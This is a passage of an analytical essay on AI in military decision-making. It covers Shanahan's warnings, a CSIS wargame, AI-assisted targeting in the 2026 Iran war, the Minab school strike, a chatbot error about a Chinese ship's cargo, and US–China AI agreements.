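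He gives reasons in an endnote to the September essay, in reply to the strategist Colin Gray. Gray argued in 1980 that competition can produce stability even when technology changes quickly, if rivals keep a tolerable military balance. Shanahan replies that this might hold for a well-understood technology, such as the warships of the late nineteenth century, but that nobody yet knows how well AI will perform in war. Leaders in China and the United States nevertheless make inflated statements about it, which could contribute to the spiral he described to the Senate in 2023.

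Shanahan wanted official and unofficial AI talks to continue and thought a formal treaty was unlikely in the near term. He noted that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan did not address further AI talks with China or any other country.

### An experiment on crisis decisions

The CSIS study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. They were randomly split into two groups, one of which knew how Purple's AI compared with Green's, while the other knew only that Purple had AI. Everything else was the same, and the organisers scripted Purple to escalate in each of three rounds.

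In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Over 60 per cent of each group chose more than one kind, and nobody relied on military force alone. The groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how forceful it was. They mostly discussed the intentions of Purple's leaders and how to get a clear message to them. CSIS concluded that human decisions remain central to managing a crisis and that AI "does not pose risks on its own".

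In the second round, Purple's missiles killed about 20 of the ally's troops and four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked across the region and hit Green's airfields, satellites and early-warning radars. The groups still gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk, but their conventional responses now differed significantly. The players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who did not responded more aggressively, hoping to end the fighting with a hard blow.

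With so few players, the finding of no difference is weak evidence that AI has no effect. If the groups were about equal, a standard comparison would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation (a moderate effect) roughly three times in four. The one positive result could also be a false alarm, because CSIS reports six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. Its researchers ask for more players, more of them from outside the United States, and a version in which the rival has no AI.

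More importantly, the experiment did not test Shanahan's claim that leaders may carefully make a human decision based on a false account. It varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but gave everyone the same accurate account of Purple's attacks. A game could test his claim by giving one group a summary from their own side's AI with a hidden mistake.

The players' discussions give Shanahan some support. Those who knew about Purple's AI considered confusing the software that advised its leaders, hoping to slow the crisis. He fears this kind of deception, and experienced officials proposed it as a way to limit escalation. Some in the other group worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its models giving outdated advice.

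CSIS also argues that software trained on history would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. This is a fair reason to expect fewer false alarms about an opponent's intentions, but the same software might miss a real attack. It also would not help much with a misidentified vehicle, because that is an error in reading a photograph rather than in predicting war.

### Forces that can survive a first strike

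Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that a government's willingness to take dangerous risks with AI depends largely on its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is confident its forces would survive has little reason to hand early warning or launch decisions to unreliable software, but one that fears losing its weapons in minutes may accept the risk. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting than the United States does. He also thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers could come from its sense of conventional inferiority. Shanahan's essay has no separate discussion of Russia.

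Horowitz offers several reasons to expect less danger than many analysts fear. Militaries want their systems to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Hunting mobile launchers is difficult even with AI, because a launcher can move after a drone finds it and before a missile arrives. Software that detects an attack sooner would give leaders more time to think. He sees the greatest danger early on, when people expect more from a technology than it can deliver. Later they may trust it too little, until experience corrects their expectations. He grants that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

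His argument explains deliberate choices about nuclear systems better than it explains the indirect influence that worries Shanahan. The United States can be confident in its missile submarines and still use AI to sort drone video, because it adopts that software for other reasons. That confidence would make the resulting errors less dangerous, though not rarer, since a president whose submarines are safe can wait for a second report.

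Conventional war can weaken that protection. Horowitz warns that a government expecting to lose a fast, AI-driven war may plan to fire nuclear weapons at the first warning of an attack or let local commanders launch them. The danger grows if conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, as in Laird's Baltic scenario.

The same is true of forces with no nuclear role. If a country keeps most of its bombers at two airfields, its leaders have only minutes to act on an AI warning of incoming missiles, and a false warning could start a war. Spreading the bombers over twenty airfields would give the leaders time to have someone check the photograph.

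## The Iran war, the Chinese ship and new US–China commitments, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, about five months after Shanahan published his warning about AI in ordinary military intelligence. In June he discussed the war on a Council on Foreign Relations panel with Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, and Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official. Shanahan was mainly concerned about how American forces were choosing targets.

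AI played little part in Shanahan's account of Iran's side of the war. He said Iran had given up on fighting the American air force and navy directly and instead sent thousands of cheap drones that, as far as anyone could tell, had no AI. One attack hit an Amazon data centre, and he expected governments to become less reluctant to strike facilities that serve both soldiers and civilians. Iran's attacks on the Gulf states needed only drones with preset coordinates. McAuliffe called these attacks "horizontal escalation", meaning that a country widens a war to new places instead of using more powerful weapons.

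### A thousand targets in a day

The American side relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and targeting software, which grew out of Shanahan's old project. Shanahan said it draws on 170 sources of intelligence and that its core still finds, classifies and tracks objects, as the early Maven did. The system also includes Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. He thought it fair to ask how much of the rest is AI and how much is ordinary software that matches records.

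Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

The strike rate alone doesn't show how long anyone deliberated over a target. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and Feldstein told the panel that this pace left about 70 seconds for each decision. Both figures assume that targets were handled one at a time. Ten teams working in parallel around the clock would have had more than 14 minutes per target. Over the whole 38 days the average was about 342 strikes a day, which would have given the same ten teams 42 minutes per target. Staff had also prepared many of the targets before the war.

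In Shanahan's description, software may help find a target, staff then nominate it, and a person, usually a three-star commander, approves the strike. Deliberate targets come from a list that staff have vetted in advance. Dynamic targets turn up during the fighting, and the whole process for them may take less than ten minutes. Extra teams can examine more nominations, but they can't help much if every nomination goes to the same commander. Shanahan said that such a commander relies on the staff and may discuss each target only very briefly.

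Shanahan worried that as a war goes on, the people approving targets may end up "rubber-stamping" them if software can always supply more. In every American conflict, he said, the prepared target list runs down after about two weeks and people start to hear "find more targets". He also questioned the purpose of a thousand strikes a day when ten well-chosen ones might be enough. The list in Iran did run down, though apparently more slowly. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that in July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Washington that it "had been mostly exhausted". This supports Shanahan's account of the pressure to find more targets, but it is not evidence that reviewers became less careful.

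A hypothetical example shows how volume and haste combine. If one nomination in 100 is wrong, a command that handles 100 a day and catches nine mistakes in ten would strike one wrong target every ten days. A command that rushes through 1,000 a day and catches only half the mistakes would strike five wrong targets every day, 50 times as many, even though the software's error rate is the same.

### What the Pentagon's rule covers

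Shanahan told the panel that nothing in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, prohibits lethal ones, including those that use AI. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase he said people could parse all day. He noted that people often conflate it with "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in international discussions. The strictest requirements apply to a weapon that selects and attacks targets independently instead of flying to a set of coordinates. Senior officials must review such a weapon before design and again before the armed forces field it.

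On this description, software that recommends targets would not trigger the two reviews, because a person formally makes the selection. Maven could therefore influence thousands of strikes without either review.

Shanahan's concern about frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, falls largely into that gap. He wanted the Pentagon to experiment with them first in a "sandbox", away from real operations. He said the companies had warned that their models were not mature enough for some uses and had advised the Pentagon to arrange independent evaluations. He was "not convinced" that this was happening before the models were used in combat. He considered help with writing an order fairly mundane, but he was more concerned about models ranking targets or suggesting courses of action, because people may rely on the machine instead of thinking for themselves.

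He was blunter about fully autonomous weapons. During a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude, he wrote that no large language model "in its current form" should be considered for such a weapon. Marcus reprinted the statement in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Shanahan opposes this use even though, by his own account, the directive could allow it after two reviews.

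### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible, but O'Connor noted in late November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry.

At the panel, Shanahan said the cause was probably human error, but stressed that he had few facts and was relying on instinct from his years in uniform. He believed an existing database listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility, and that people reviewing newer images had missed the school. He also thought Central Command probably had too few targeting specialists. He told the Los Angeles Times that the profession had declined while the military focused on counterterrorism, but that a command has no excuse for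 failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the newspaper's findings. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

Shanahan suggested that AI might have caught the mistake by comparing the target with other sources, such as Google Maps. But three sources later told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform already contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, another automatic warning might not have prevented the strike.

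In September Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's internal inquiry blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, as EconoTimes noted in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts can all be true. People may have left a wrong entry in a database, Maven may have passed it on as a recommendation, and people in a hurry may have accepted that recommendation. Shanahan could then be right that AI was not the root cause, and Minab would still be a case of the automation bias he had warned about. In March he told Albergotti (2026), for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reliance on machines risked "short-circuiting critical human review".

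Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, as The Yeshiva World reported in *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is close to what Shanahan suggested. It will help only if the software checks the database against other sources, and if somebody has time to act on its warnings.

He also wants the Pentagon to compare how well humans, machines and the two together perform. In the early days of Maven he sometimes felt that people held machines to a higher standard than humans, and he said that only data could show what the standard should be. The Pentagon could get such data by randomly assigning several hundred old target files, for which investigators know the truth, to analysts, software or both. The test would have to count military sites wrongly rejected as well as schools wrongly approved, since a system could avoid every bad strike by rejecting everything. It would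 also need the time pressure of a real campaign, or the analysts would look more careful than they are in war.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the Iran war (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes the sequence of events.

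An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

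CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. One source said the report "almost started a war", a claim that is hard to judge. In 1993, with no chatbot involved, the United States accused the Chinese ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in a Saudi port found none. The accusation caused a bitter diplomatic dispute but no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, particularly if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby.

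The story appeared a year after Shanahan's essay on nuclear command and closely fits its argument. The error came from a language model in ordinary intelligence work, and the second use of AI made the claim look more official without testing it. Later readers had little reason to suspect the error because the report had the usual format. With a label disclosing that a chatbot had identified the cargo, like the disclosure Shanahan proposed for nuclear assessments, they would have known what to check.

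Speed played a smaller part, because forces needed time to reach the ship and officials could use that time to look again. If the plan had been to fire a missile rather than board the ship, the same report might have led to an attack. People caught the mistake, but only after aircraft were in the air. The public heard about the report because it was caught, so the case can't show how many false reports get through, or how many accurate ones chatbots have helped analysts write.

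If a Chinese sailor had died in the boarding, Washington would have faced the same problem as in the role-play about the dead pilot. The chatbot's log would have been its best evidence of an honest mistake, but the log would probably have contained classified intercepts.

### The January strategy

CNN also found that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The Pentagon's AI strategy, released in January, had pushed them to move faster. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it requires the armed forces to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and lets a Barrier Removal Board waive testing requirements that are not written into law. They consider the removal of barriers long overdue, but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, the work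 of ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its main aims, but gave no office responsibility for that work and directed no money to it.

Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that he liked about 80 per cent of the strategy. He objected to "going fast at all costs" and to the way it conflated responsible AI with diversity programmes, which he said had nothing to do with each other. He was angriest about a promise to use only frontier models that provide "objective truth". He said no such model can do that, so the promise showed a misunderstanding of the technology. An analyst who believes a model provides objective truth will see little reason to check what it says about a ship's cargo.

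The 30-day rule does follow the first half of Shanahan's 2023 advice, which was to field early and keep testing. A month may be enough to test how well a model summarises documents, but it is hardly enough to try the model in a large exercise with real staff. A newer model may also arrive before anyone has learned the faults of the last one.

### How the war looked to Chinese experts

Shanahan also said that Chinese participants in the unofficial talks kept hearing how much AI the United States was using against Iran, and assumed it would use AI everywhere, even in its nuclear forces. Americans told them this was wrong, but "the headlines are the headlines". He feared that other countries would decide they had no choice but to keep up, especially when American leaders talked about lethality and speed and seemed less interested in testing.

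This is one man's summary of private conversations, and Chinese experts may have reason to exaggerate their alarm to Americans. Still, their inference is understandable. O'Connor writes that in March Cooper publicly praised AI tools for helping leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". A Chinese planner can't see inside American nuclear command and may treat the visible war as the best available evidence. Even if the belief is false, Beijing could automate its own warning systems to match the supposed American programme, and both countries could then have less time to correct a mistake in a crisis.

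### The agreements of September and November

Shanahan told the panel that guardrails and international agreements would be hard to get, "but you need something". Three months later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' wording. The White House referred to "SI incidents", using an abbreviation of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council referred to "AI incidents". Neither quoted sentence defines an incident or mentions military ones, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover a drone collision or a false report about a ship. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than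 people, and under that definition a chatbot's mistake about cargo would not count. An undefined term had already caused trouble for Shanahan's group.

The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An accident involving an autonomous weapon could plausibly fall under either the AI safety channel or the military one. Unless officials decide beforehand which to use, the two governments may try to reach each other on different channels.

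Even with a channel that clearly covered military incidents, the United States might not have told Beijing about the Chinese ship. American forces had called off the boarding, and telling Beijing would have meant admitting that they had planned it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control".

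Bessent's version is broader than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it would be easy to satisfy. People were involved throughout the ship case, and a commander who approves a target after a few seconds is also involved. As Bessent described it, the understanding did not cover testing, time for review or the investigation of accidents, the subjects Shanahan and his colleagues had worked on.

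Russia is not a party to these agreements. Shanahan said that Russia and China were "gleefully accepting" the chance to weaken the United States, and that one or both might have helped Iran with coordinates for the strike on the Amazon data centre. Press reports said that Russia had given Iran imagery and targeting data on American forces, and McAuliffe found the reports credible. If such data helped to kill Americans, Washington might hold Moscow responsible, and the war could widen. Shanahan did not describe that sequence to the panel, and he said the extent of the assistance was still in question.
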